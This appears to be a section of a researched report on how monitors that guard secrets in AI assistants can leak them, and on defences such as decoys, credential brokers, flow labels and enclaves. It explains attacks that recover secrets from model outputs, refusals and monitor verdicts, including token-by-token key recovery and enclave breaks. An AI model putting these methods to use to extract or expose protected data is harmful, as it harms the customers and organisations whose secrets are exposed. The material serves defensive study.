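In the stories, a human reader could notice the hints. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, looked for traces that a reader wouldn't notice. They put a random code in the context (the text a model has available while it answers) of eight commercial models and told the models to keep it private. All eight refused to reveal the code when asked directly. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as for lists of random numbers, and trained a separate program for each model to guess the code from the replies. They trained these programs on replies produced with codes they had chosen themselves.

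The program recovered every two-digit code in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit codes, it got the whole code right 82% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while random guessing would be right 0.01% of the time. For GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, it did no better than chance on codes of four or more digits. These figures are for the combination of request and method that revealed the most. Open-ended requests revealed almost nothing.

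Fairoze and colleagues think the main cause is that models avoid writing the secret number. Suppose a model produces two-digit numbers evenly but never writes the secret one. Any other number has a 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, chance of being absent from 1,000 numbers, so a missing number is almost certainly the secret. Real models produce some numbers more often than others even without a secret to avoid, so the guessing program must first learn how often each model normally produces each number.

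Several results support this explanation. When the context held other numbers of the same length, the program could recover only the protected one. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more strongly also revealed more, although this mostly reflects the difference between the models that leaked and those that didn't. For Claude Opus 4.6, the program guessed 64% of digits correctly under a long, emphatic secrecy policy, compared with 5% under a one-line instruction.

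In a test closer to the insurer's case notes, the researchers also trained a program to detect from Claude Opus 4.6's routine writing whether particular facts about a user, such as a health condition, were in the model's context. It detected 64% of the facts that were present but wrongly reported 32% of those that weren't. A language model that checked the text for explicit leaks found 8% of the facts, while the program found 14% when adjusted to raise equally few false alarms. The improvement is modest, and the test covered only one invented user.

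Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, recovered four-digit PINs without training a guessing program. They assumed that the observer has a copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, whose weights anyone can download, and knows roughly how its instructions are worded. The model held a PIN and produced lists of ten random even numbers. For each candidate PIN s, the observer can use the copy to calculate how likely the model would have been to write the lists y₁, y₂ and so on. The best guess is the PIN with the highest total

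Σ (1/Tᵢ) log P(yᵢ | s),

where Tᵢ is the number of tokens in list i. Dividing by it gives every list equal weight.

Each list gives little information about the PIN, but the information accumulates across lists. Picking one PIN out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, or two-thirds of a bit from each of 20 lists. The researchers first discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. From about 20 lists per PIN, they then identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly and had 36 of the 50 among their top five guesses.

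The attack was weaker with other models, finding one of six PINs with Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six with OLMo-2-7B. An observer who used the wrong model to calculate the probabilities did much worse. When the model chose numbers only from one to ten, its lists hardly varied, and the observer couldn't tell which PIN the model held.

### Why no digest could flag these lists

When Bhardwaj and colleagues discarded the near matches, they in effect ran a stricter monitor than the insurer's, one that held the PIN in plain text and also caught slightly altered versions of it. Every remaining list would pass a hash, a Bloom filter, PSI or a similarity hash, because these all compare the secret with the content of the answer, and the two have nothing in common. The same list could have come from a model with a different PIN, or with none. The information is in how often the model produces one list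 rather than another, and a digest of the PIN can't be used to measure those frequencies.

A monitor would need the PIN itself and a copy of the model to measure the pattern, because it would have to repeat the observer's calculation. Even then, no particular list would clearly warrant blocking, since each one reveals less than a bit on average. Blocking the most revealing lists would also change which lists users receive in a way that depends on the PIN.

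These patterns arise without any intention to leak, but they do harm only when someone collects and analyses many answers, so a claims handler who reads an ordinary reply learns nothing from them. Summaries, translations and connections between notes matter much more for the insurer's everyday accidents. But someone determined to learn a short code may be able to do so with requests that break no rule and answers that contain nothing to match.

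## Does the monitor's own verdict give the secret away?

A user can also learn secrets from which answers the monitor blocks. Suppose someone asks the insurer's assistant to repeat a nine-digit number. The monitor blocks the answer only if the number belongs to a customer, so the user finds out whether the guess was right. The model doesn't need access to the secret, because the user supplies the guess. The method works whether the monitor checks the number against a plain list, a keyed hash or a list it can reach only through private set intersection.

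*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) describes a filter of this kind for company assistants. If the secrets are nine-digit codes, the filter checks any nine-digit number in an answer against a database of known codes. A user who sees which answers get through can test, one number at a time, which codes are in the database.

Guessing a four-digit PIN this way takes 5,000 tries on average. Testing many PINs at once is much faster, because a 2,000-character answer has room for 400 PINs separated by spaces, so 25 answers cover all 10,000. When the monitor blocks one of these lists, the user can test half of it, then half of what remains, and find the PIN within nine more answers. An owner who wants to limit guessing therefore has to count the strings the monitor checks rather than the answers.

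With ID numbers, a block shows that the number is real but not whose it is. But if the monitor also requires the customer's surname nearby, as exact data match can, a user who knows the last four digits of a customer's number could try all 100,000 possibilities next to that customer's name. A block would usually mean that the number was right. Facts are even easier to confirm. If the monitor blocks "the customer has epilepsy" but passes the same sentence about asthma, the user has confirmed the diagnosis in two tries.

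ChatGPT users exposed part of a hidden list like this around the start of December 2024. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that they noticed the chat ending whenever the name David Mayer came up. Its reporter then found two law professors whose names had the same effect. The AI Incident Database attributes this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. By 3 December, Willison (2024) had listed six names and noted that many belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Anyone who had followed those complaints would have had a short list of names to try.

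### Finding a long secret piece by piece

If the monitor matches short windows, a user can find a long secret in stages. Suppose it uses Shu and Yao's eight-character windows on a 16-digit card number, and the user already knows the first eight digits. The next window contains seven known digits and one unknown digit, so the user can find the ninth digit in at most ten tries. Repeating this for the other digits reveals the whole number in at most 80 tries, compared with up to 100 million if the monitor reacted only to complete card numbers. A thief could do the same offline with a stolen table, but the user needs only the monitor's verdicts.

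Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed that this also works for much longer secrets. They studied filters like the one Ippolito and colleagues built, which block any run of tokens from the training text. If such a filter never misses, any run that gets through is not on its list. But a run that doesn't appear isn't necessarily on the list, because the model might not have written it anyway. To tell these cases apart, they compared the output with and without the filter where users could switch it off. Where the filter was permanent, they worded requests so that the model would almost certainly write the text unless the filter blocked it.

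In their main experiment, they built a Bloom filter of every 20-token run in the training text of the GPT-Neo models and added 1,000 private SSH keys. The models had never seen these keys, so only the filter could reveal them. The attacker started from the standard line that opens every such key file and extended it one token at a time. Each test of a possible next token was more than 99.9% accurate, but there were over 10,000 candidates, so even a 0.1% error rate would leave about ten wrong ones at each step. The attacker therefore followed the likelier candidates first and dropped those that led nowhere.

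It recovered about 90% of the keys, using 338,000 to 376,000 queries on average, depending on the model. The largest model had over 20 times as many parameters as the smallest but gave almost the same result, as we would expect if the information came from the filter. At the insurer, 340,000 queries would be about ten days of the assistant's normal traffic.

This was a simulation. The insurer can prevent this search by using a single window as long as the key. Each verdict then tests a complete key, so a partly correct guess gets the same verdict as a wrong one. But the monitor then misses a key that the model truncates or splits across two lines. Storing only separate blocks of a document protects it in a similar way, except where the text is predictable.

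Debenedetti and colleagues point out that training the model with differential privacy wouldn't help, because a single training example can still decide whether the filter blocks an output.

The researchers also tested the filter in GitHub's Copilot by checking which additions to tqdm, a popular open-source library, Copilot could write with the filter on. It could write every addition made after October 2021, so they concluded that GitHub probably last collected the data then. Other OpenAI models of the time had the same cut-off date. The results for earlier additions were less clean, because Copilot could also write some code that it had probably trained on. Its filter appears to match text only approximately, and GitHub has not published how it works.

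### Newer models

A model's own refusals can give the secret away, just as a monitor's blocks can. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave 363 models a random 16-character code and told them never to reveal it or to confirm or deny guesses. They got 296 of the models to write out the code, so in most cases an attacker would not need a subtler method, such as inferring the code from refusals.

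In a smaller test, they asked three models to repeat lists of random three-character strings. No model refused when none of the strings came from the code. When the lists included the code's first three characters, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 10 times out of 20 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro refused 8 times, while Gemini 3.8 Flash never refused. MiMo sometimes repeated everything except the fragment and explained that the missing item overlapped with confidential information.

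If the code uses upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits, there are 62^3, or 238,328, possible three-character fragments, compared with about 5 × 10^28 possible codes. But Serpa and colleagues tested only one fragment and did not try to recover a complete code this way.

Verdicts can also reveal more general rules. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a close imitation of a guardrail using only its visible decisions.

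### Blocking more than the secret

Designers of statistical databases have the same problem with refusals. These databases answer questions about groups but refuse to give any answer that would reveal one person's value. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A user asks for the sum of three numbers and gets 15, then asks for the largest of the three and gets a refusal. If the largest were 9, the answer wouldn't show which of the three it was, so the database would have given it. The database refuses only if the largest is 5, so the user can infer from the refusal that all three are 5.

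In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed basing refusals only on the questions and earlier answers, which the user already knows. The user could then predict every refusal, so would learn nothing from it. In the example, the database would refuse to give the largest number whatever the three values were.

A monitor that follows this principle would block every nine-digit number, whether or not it is a real ID number, so employees couldn't get invoice numbers either. A compromise is to block the real ID numbers and a fixed set of others, either decoys or the accidental matches of a shortened hash. The formula for a thief's chance of success with shortened hashes also gives the chance that a blocked number is real. The table assumes that 10,000 of the insurer's million monthly answers contain one nine-digit number each.

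| Share of harmless numbers blocked | Chance that a blocked number is real | Harmless answers blocked a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 50% | About 10 |
| 1% | 9% | About 100 |
| 5.8% | 1.7% | About 580 |
| All | 0.1% | Nearly 10,000 |

Blocking 1% of harmless numbers seems acceptable, since it stops only about 100 extra answers a month. But a block would still raise the chance that a number is real from one in a thousand to one in 11. If the monitor also looks for surnames, the decoys need names too, or a guesser could use the name to rule them out.

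When the secret is a fact, the monitor has to block a much wider class of sentences. To hide one customer's epilepsy, it would have to block every sentence that links the customer to any illness, including those a claims handler needs.

The extra blocks must also be the same every time. If the monitor decided at random whether to block each match, or changed its threshold from one answer to the next, it would let some real leaks through, and a user could average out the randomness by repeating the question. MiMo refused only 40% of the lists that contained the fragment, but at that rate ten attempts would produce at least one refusal more than 99% of the time.

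### Making the response less informative

AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes how a company can replace the whole answer with a message or replace only the sensitive part with a tag such as {EMAIL}. The tag lets an honest user read the rest of the answer. But if the monitor matched real values, the tag would also show which string was on the list, so a user could test hundreds of guesses in one answer without repeatedly halving the batch to find the match. Amazon's filter carries less of this risk because, according to AWS, it recognises sensitive information from context and patterns. Its tag shows that a string looks like an e-mail address, which the user could already see.

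When Google's Gemini stops an answer for repeating existing text, it labels the answer "RECITATION" and sometimes links to the matching source, according to *Encountering the finishReason*, a developer's post on a Google forum. Another developer's post, *finishReason*, describes the same label appearing when an assistant summarised contracts and court reports that its users had uploaded. Those users saw only a general error. A vague message reveals less to someone guessing at the secret, but it also leaves other users unsure what went wrong.

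The monitor could avoid a visible response by letting the answer through and alerting staff. Someone guessing at the secret then learns nothing from the monitor, but if the leak is real, the user has already read it. This is acceptable for an access key that the owner can replace within minutes, although a long random key hardly needs the protection, since nobody will guess it. A diagnosis needs it more because it is easier to guess, but the insurer can't undo the leak once the user has read it.

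Replacing the secret with harmless text would prevent the leak, and an employee who had asked an ordinary question might not notice. Someone who had asked for a particular number would see that it was missing. Response time can also reveal a refusal. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports that an attacker sharing a machine with the victim could detect some models' refusals from timing alone, because a short refusal takes less time than a full answer. This failed with Mistral-7B, which refused only 2 of 22 test prompts and answered the rest at full length.

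The monitor could also ignore any string that the user typed first. The user learns nothing new when the model repeats it, and leaving it unblocked avoids confirming a correct guess. This would stop the simplest guessing without weakening leak prevention, but a determined user could ask the model to calculate the guessed number instead of typing it themselves.

### Limits and delays

Query limits work better at a company than on a public website, because employees can't easily open new accounts. If the insurer allowed each employee 200 answers a day, one account would need more than four and a half years to make 340,000 queries, but a hundred accounts working together would need 17 days.

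How much a query limit helps depends on the secret. Random ID numbers are all equally likely, so an attacker with a tenth as many guesses finds a tenth as many numbers. A limit helps less with passwords, because an attacker can try the most popular ones first. In Pal and colleagues' simulation of an exact-match password checker, an attacker with ten queries per user still found a quarter as many passwords as one with 1,000. A diagnosis may take only two or three guesses, fewer than any practical limit.

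Delays have a similar weakness. Adding ten seconds to every answer would make 5,000 guesses at a PIN take 14 hours and 340,000 queries take 39 days. But every employee would also wait ten seconds for each answer, and an attacker with several accounts could run queries in parallel. Delaying only users who have triggered a block wouldn't slow someone who tries PINs one at a time, because the monitor doesn't block anything until a guess is right.

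Counting blocks has the same gap. detection.fyi's *Unusual High Denied Sensitive Information Policy Blocks Detected* reproduces a rule that alerts staff when Amazon's filter blocks sensitive information unusually often. The rule could catch someone recovering a key token by token, since every correct token triggers the filter, but it would miss a search for one PIN, which triggers only one block, at the end.

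The monitor could catch a group working together by looking for similar guesses across all accounts, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that this can expose what other users have asked. They tested a published defence that stores every user's queries and rejects anything too similar to an earlier one. The researchers submitted 1,000 images that other users had already sent and 1,000 that they hadn't, and could tell which group every image belonged to. If the insurer's monitor worked this way, an employee could find out whether a colleague had asked about a particular customer.

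Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the defence could wait for a random number of similar queries before reacting, but they didn't test this. Counting all guesses together, whatever their content, would expose much less about individual users. But one attacker could then use up the whole company's allowance of guesses.

### What the staff can see

When the monitor blocks an answer, the text may still remain in the company's records. The cloud-security company Prowler warns that when the guardrails in Amazon's Bedrock service block a message or mask personal information, the logs can still contain the user's input and the model's response in plain text. If the insurer's monitor catches ten real leaks a month and keeps the text for a year, a thief who copies the alerts gets about 120 secrets without guessing any of them. The reviewers' notes may also show which alerts were real leaks.

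Reviewers need to see some of this text to recognise false alarms. Microsoft's leak-detection alerts show the matched content and its context only to staff with a special viewer role. According to Microsoft's *Share data loss prevention alerts (preview)*, anyone who reviews a shared alert needs that role, but access to the full source is optional. Microsoft's *Ability to preview content in Insider Risk Management Alerts* (2026) announces a more recent feature, on by default, that lets investigators read supported content inside an alert without first opening a case.

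At a thousand false alarms a month, the insurer's reviewers could see a thousand harmless answers, some of which would contain details about customers. Silent alerts and decoys hide more from users, but they add to the reviewers' work and so can expose more to staff. The insurer could encrypt the matched text so that only a few reviewers can read it, and delete it after they decide. Or it could record only that a certain customer's ID number matched, but then nobody could check from the alert whether the answer was about that customer.

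An outside vendor that runs the monitor also sees every matching string, even if decoys or shortened hashes leave some doubt about which matches are real. If the insurer then replaces a key or closes the alert as a false alarm, the vendor learns whether the string was a real secret. The insurer could keep the outcome to itself, but then the vendor could not tell which false alarms to fix.

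## What can be done without giving the monitor a digest at all?

A thief who steals a digest of a guessable secret can always test guesses against it. To avoid this, the insurer could have the monitor look for the general format of a secret, or for fake secrets planted among the real ones. The insurer could also keep secrets away from the model, or control where the model's answers may go. Or it could give the monitor the plain list of secrets, but run the monitor inside hardware that hides the list from the operator.

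| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format detector | Keys with a known format, even unlisted ones | Most customer data, and all facts and ideas | A public rule |
| Decoys | Bulk copying, and use of stolen text | Most leaks of a single record | Worthless values, and a warning of which to avoid |
| Credential broker | Nothing, but the model has no key to leak | Misuse of a key, and any data the model must read | Every key, if the thief breaks into the broker |
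| Flow labels | Data going to the wrong person, in any wording | Data with the wrong label | A guide to which data is sensitive |
| Secure enclave | Whatever a monitor with the plain list could catch | Leaks that even that monitor wouldn't recognise | Encrypted data, or the whole list if the enclave fails |

### Format detectors

Some access keys are easy to recognise because the company that issues them designed them that way. Until 2021, many of GitHub's access tokens, which let a program act for a user, were strings of 40 hexadecimal characters that looked just like hashes. GitHub replaced them with tokens of the same length in three parts:

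1. The token starts with three letters and an underscore, such as ghp_ for a personal access token. Standard Base64 doesn't use underscores, so encoded data is unlikely to contain this prefix by accident.
2. Thirty random letters and digits follow, with about 178 bits of entropy.
3. The last six characters are a checksum, which anyone can calculate with a standard formula.

GitHub expected the prefix alone to cut its scanner's false-positive rate to 0.5%. The six-character checksum removes nearly all the remaining false positives. Six letters and digits have 62^6, or about 57 billion, possible values, and only one is right for a given token, so an invented token in a tutorial will almost never pass.

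A monitor with this rule can catch a token that the insurer forgot it had. A thief who copies the monitor gets only a published formula, and a user who sees the verdict learns nothing about the insurer's tokens. However, the monitor can't determine whether a token belongs to the insurer or still works. Semgrep's *Secrets Story* gives a command that tests a token by sending it to GitHub, which returns the code 200 if the token is valid and 401 if it isn't.

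Format detectors also have to be updated when token formats change. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that the tokens it issues to installed apps would grow from 40 characters to about 520. They still start with ghs_, but a detector that expects 36 letters or digits after that prefix may miss them, because the new format has another underscore soon after it. GitHub published a broader pattern in May, revising it on the 26th. The new tokens carry a signature, but outside programs can't verify it, so a monitor can't use it to rule out fakes.

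Strict rules reduce false alarms but miss more real secrets. Semgrep explains that scanners often require a token to stand apart from neighbouring letters, so that they ignore chance matches inside long encoded strings. But program code often represents a line break as \n, and if a token comes straight after it, the letter n touches the token and the scanner misses the secret. Encoding a token in Base64 also hides its prefix, though GitHub's *About secret scanning patterns* lists some tokens that its scanner also recognises in Base64.

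Passwords have no fixed format, so GitHub uses AI to find them. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes an extra check in which a language model looks at how the surrounding code uses a suspicious value, such as whether it goes into a login request. The check removed 75.76% of a set of alerts that customers had confirmed were false. GitHub does not report how many real secrets it dismissed.

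Customer data is harder to recognise because it wasn't designed to be recognisable. A nine-digit string could be an ID number or an invoice number. Card numbers have a check digit, but one random number in ten passes the check. Diagnoses and merger plans can be worded in any way. The insurer could add a prefix and checksum to the claim numbers it issues, but it can't do the same for government ID numbers or diagnoses.

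### Decoys

A decoy, or canary, is a worthless value that looks like a secret or marks a confidential text. The insurer could add fake customers to its database, or a random string to each claim file, and have the monitor look only for those. The monitor can hold them in plain text because they reveal nothing about real customers. Since the decoy itself does no harm, the monitor can also let it through and alert staff silently, so the user can't tell that it was detected. The main risk is that a thief who steals the list of decoys will know which records to avoid.

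In 2026 the security company Dragos used decoys to find out whether AI providers were leaking their customers' prompts. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the team put decoys in two million prompts and found breaches at three providers. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the prompts contained unique web links and working Amazon cloud keys for empty accounts. Each key appeared in only one request, so any attempt to use it showed which prompt had leaked and which model and privacy setting the request had used.

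In the largest breach, attackers stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. They tested some keys within hours, then looked for stored files and passwords and tried to create new accounts to keep their access. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, which suggests to Dragos that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. None of the three providers knew of the theft until Dragos told them.

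OpenRouter is a service that forwards requests to many providers. In response to the incidents covered in its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it removed three providers and stopped listing 125 endpoints as keeping no customer data. Each endpoint is a provider's access point for one model.

When a decoy link is opened, a person or program has read the text that contained it, but that reader may not be a thief. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a news summary in Chinese, the AI company MiniMax said its security system had collected links from some requests and opened some of them automatically. In another of Dragos's findings, someone posted a decoy link in a workplace chat 24 days after the team had sent it to a Chinese AI lab's model. Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had access to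 a stored copy.

If no decoy is used, that proves much less. Suppose a thief copies 1% of requests at random and tries every key. The chance that 300 decoys all go unused is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so seeing none used would be fairly good evidence against such a thief. But a thief may steal only at certain times, as in October, or read the prompts without ever using the keys.

Decoys are also better at detecting bulk theft than the insurer's everyday accidental leaks. If the insurer adds 100 fake customers to its million real ones, a thief who copies 50,000 random records has a 99% chance of taking at least one fake. If the assistant instead leaks ten random records a month, one at a time, it will leak a fake about once every 83 years on average. In practice, fakes would leak even less often, because employees have no reason to ask about customers who don't exist.

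Putting a random string in every claim file would cover all the customers. The monitor would catch an answer that copied a whole file, but an answer that quoted one paragraph or summarised the case would normally leave the string out.

### Keeping secrets away from the model

A model can't leak a secret that it never receives, even through the statistical patterns in harmless answers described earlier. In *Dragos Canary Study*, McDaniel (2026) argues that access keys should never be in a prompt, because a request may pass through several companies that can each read all of it. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells a tool that blocks such prompts, but the thefts that Dragos found support the argument.

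#### Credential brokers

A credential broker lets the assistant use a key without seeing it. When an employee asks why a payment failed, the assistant sends the broker a request to look up the payment. The broker checks the request against the insurer's rules, adds the key and forwards the request to the payment system. It returns only the result, so the assistant can't put the key in its answer, even spelled backwards. If the payment system's reply contains the key, the broker should remove the key before returning the result.

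The broker doesn't prevent misuse, because someone who tricks the assistant can still have it request anything the rules allow. The broker also holds every key in usable form, so thieves would target those keys as they did the ones stored in LiteLLM's gateway. Short-lived keys limit the damage. GitHub's installation tokens, for example, expire after an hour.

The insurer can treat some customer data the same way. If the assistant only needs to copy an ID number into a letter, it can write a placeholder, and another program can insert the real number afterwards. This doesn't work for case notes that the assistant has to summarise, because it has to read them.

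#### Flow labels

For data that the model must read, the insurer can restrict where the results go. Each piece of data gets a label that lists who may see it, and anything derived from several pieces may go only to people on all their lists. Suppose claims staff and medical advisers may read the case notes, while claims staff and accountants may read the payment records. Only claims staff may then read a summary of both. The software doesn't have to recognise a secret in the summary, so the restriction works even if the model rewords or translates the secret.

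Any word a language model writes could depend on anything in its context, so to be safe, the software has to apply the combined restrictions of everything in that context to the whole answer. After the assistant reads one restricted file, the software may block harmless answers for the rest of the conversation.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that reduces this problem by dividing the work. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which can't take actions, extracts information from documents when the program needs it. Ordinary software runs the program, uses labels to track where each value came from and who may read it, and checks those labels before sending anything.

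CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style jobs such as handling e-mail, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Losing seven percentage points seems acceptable in return for restricting confidential data. But AgentDojo tests whether hostile instructions hidden in documents can take over an assistant, so the result doesn't show how many accidental leaks the labels would stop.

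Labels also depend on people setting them correctly. If the insurer gives all its staff access to every claim file, the assistant can tell any of them about a customer's epilepsy without breaking a rule. Even with correct labels, a program can reveal a private value indirectly, for instance through the number of web pages it requests.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that the operator can't read it. The insurer could run the monitor there with the plain list:

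1. The processor loads the monitor's program into the enclave and signs a hash of it. This signed statement is called an attestation.
2. The insurer checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches the program it approved.
3. It sends the list of secrets, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.
4. The monitor compares answers with the list, and only its verdicts leave the enclave.

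Inside the enclave, the monitor could compare embeddings or ask a language model whether an answer reveals a customer's diagnosis. A thief who copies the disk gets only encrypted data. But users can still learn about the secrets from the verdicts, so the insurer needs the same limits on guessing as before.

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this protection slows a model. Llama 2 7B, an open language model, took 0.0530 seconds to process a 100-token text on an unprotected machine and 0.0535 seconds in an enclave. With a cryptographic protocol that lets two parties run a model without showing each other their data, it took 12.3 seconds and had to send about 39 gigabytes per text. A million texts of that length would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 142 days with the protocol.

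#### The double-blind evaluation

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners used enclaves to test a model without the evaluators or the developer having to show their material to each other (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Outside evaluators want to hide their test questions so that a developer can't train a model on them, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the model.

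OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in more detail. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested the model with unpublished prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the submission and approval of each side's code and data, then ran the test in enclaves on Google's cloud. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

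In 2024, an earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only public material, including the model GPT-2. The 2026 test protected things that both sides wanted to keep secret. The insurer could use the same arrangement with an outside vendor, which would supply its detection model without seeing the insurer's list.

Both sides still have to control what leaves the enclave, because a program could put secrets in its results. Tinfoil (2026), which provides enclaves, describes a design by the think tank Pour Demain in which an auditor can study a model's internal activity but not take away its weights. The design restricts and monitors all data the auditor exports.

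In the August test, Google also ran the cloud that hosted the enclaves, so the evaluators relied on the chips and the enclave software to hide their prompts from Google.

#### Physical attacks

In 2025, three groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat this protection by putting a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. *Battering RAM*, by De Meulemeester and colleagues, used a board costing about $50 to redirect memory requests and break into both Intel and AMD enclaves. *WireTap*, by Seto and colleagues, and *TEE.fail*, by Chuang and colleagues, recorded the encrypted data passing between processor and memory, with equipment costing less than $1,000.

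Those recordings were useful because the processors always encrypted the same value at the same memory address to the same ciphertext. An attacker could see when a value repeated, as with an unsalted hash, and use this to work out secret keys. WireTap obtained the key that an Intel processor uses to sign attestations. TEE.fail did the same on newer machines with DDR5 memory and also attacked AMD's enclaves.

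With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave. The insurer would check the signature, find nothing wrong and send the attacker its whole list. TEE.fail also used stolen keys to undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, which depends partly on the processor beside them.

Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable if the threat is a thief who breaks in over the internet, but a dishonest operator could open the server, so the insurer would also have to trust the data centre's physical security and staff.

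#### Flaws in the software

Attackers have also broken into enclave services without touching the hardware. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two recent cases. Phala, apparently one of the providers that OpenRouter removed, had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Attackers reached it through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Miller argues that the enclave would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

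NEAR AI's enclave worked, but the software inside it had a function that could run new code without a password. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker reached that function through a bug in another of the company's programs and ran malicious code. An attestation couldn't have prevented this, because it identifies the running program but doesn't show whether that program is safe.

Outside reviews had come close to finding the problem. The software company teemoon noted the missing password in August but missed both the function's ability to run code and the bug that exposed it. Miller also describes a flaw at the AI service Venice that let anyone who controlled its servers substitute their own encryption key and read users' answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed it.

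An attacker who ran code inside the insurer's enclave could read the plain list without guessing anything. The insurer can limit what is exposed by storing its random access keys as hashes even inside the enclave, and keeping in plain form only the secrets that the monitor has to recognise by meaning.
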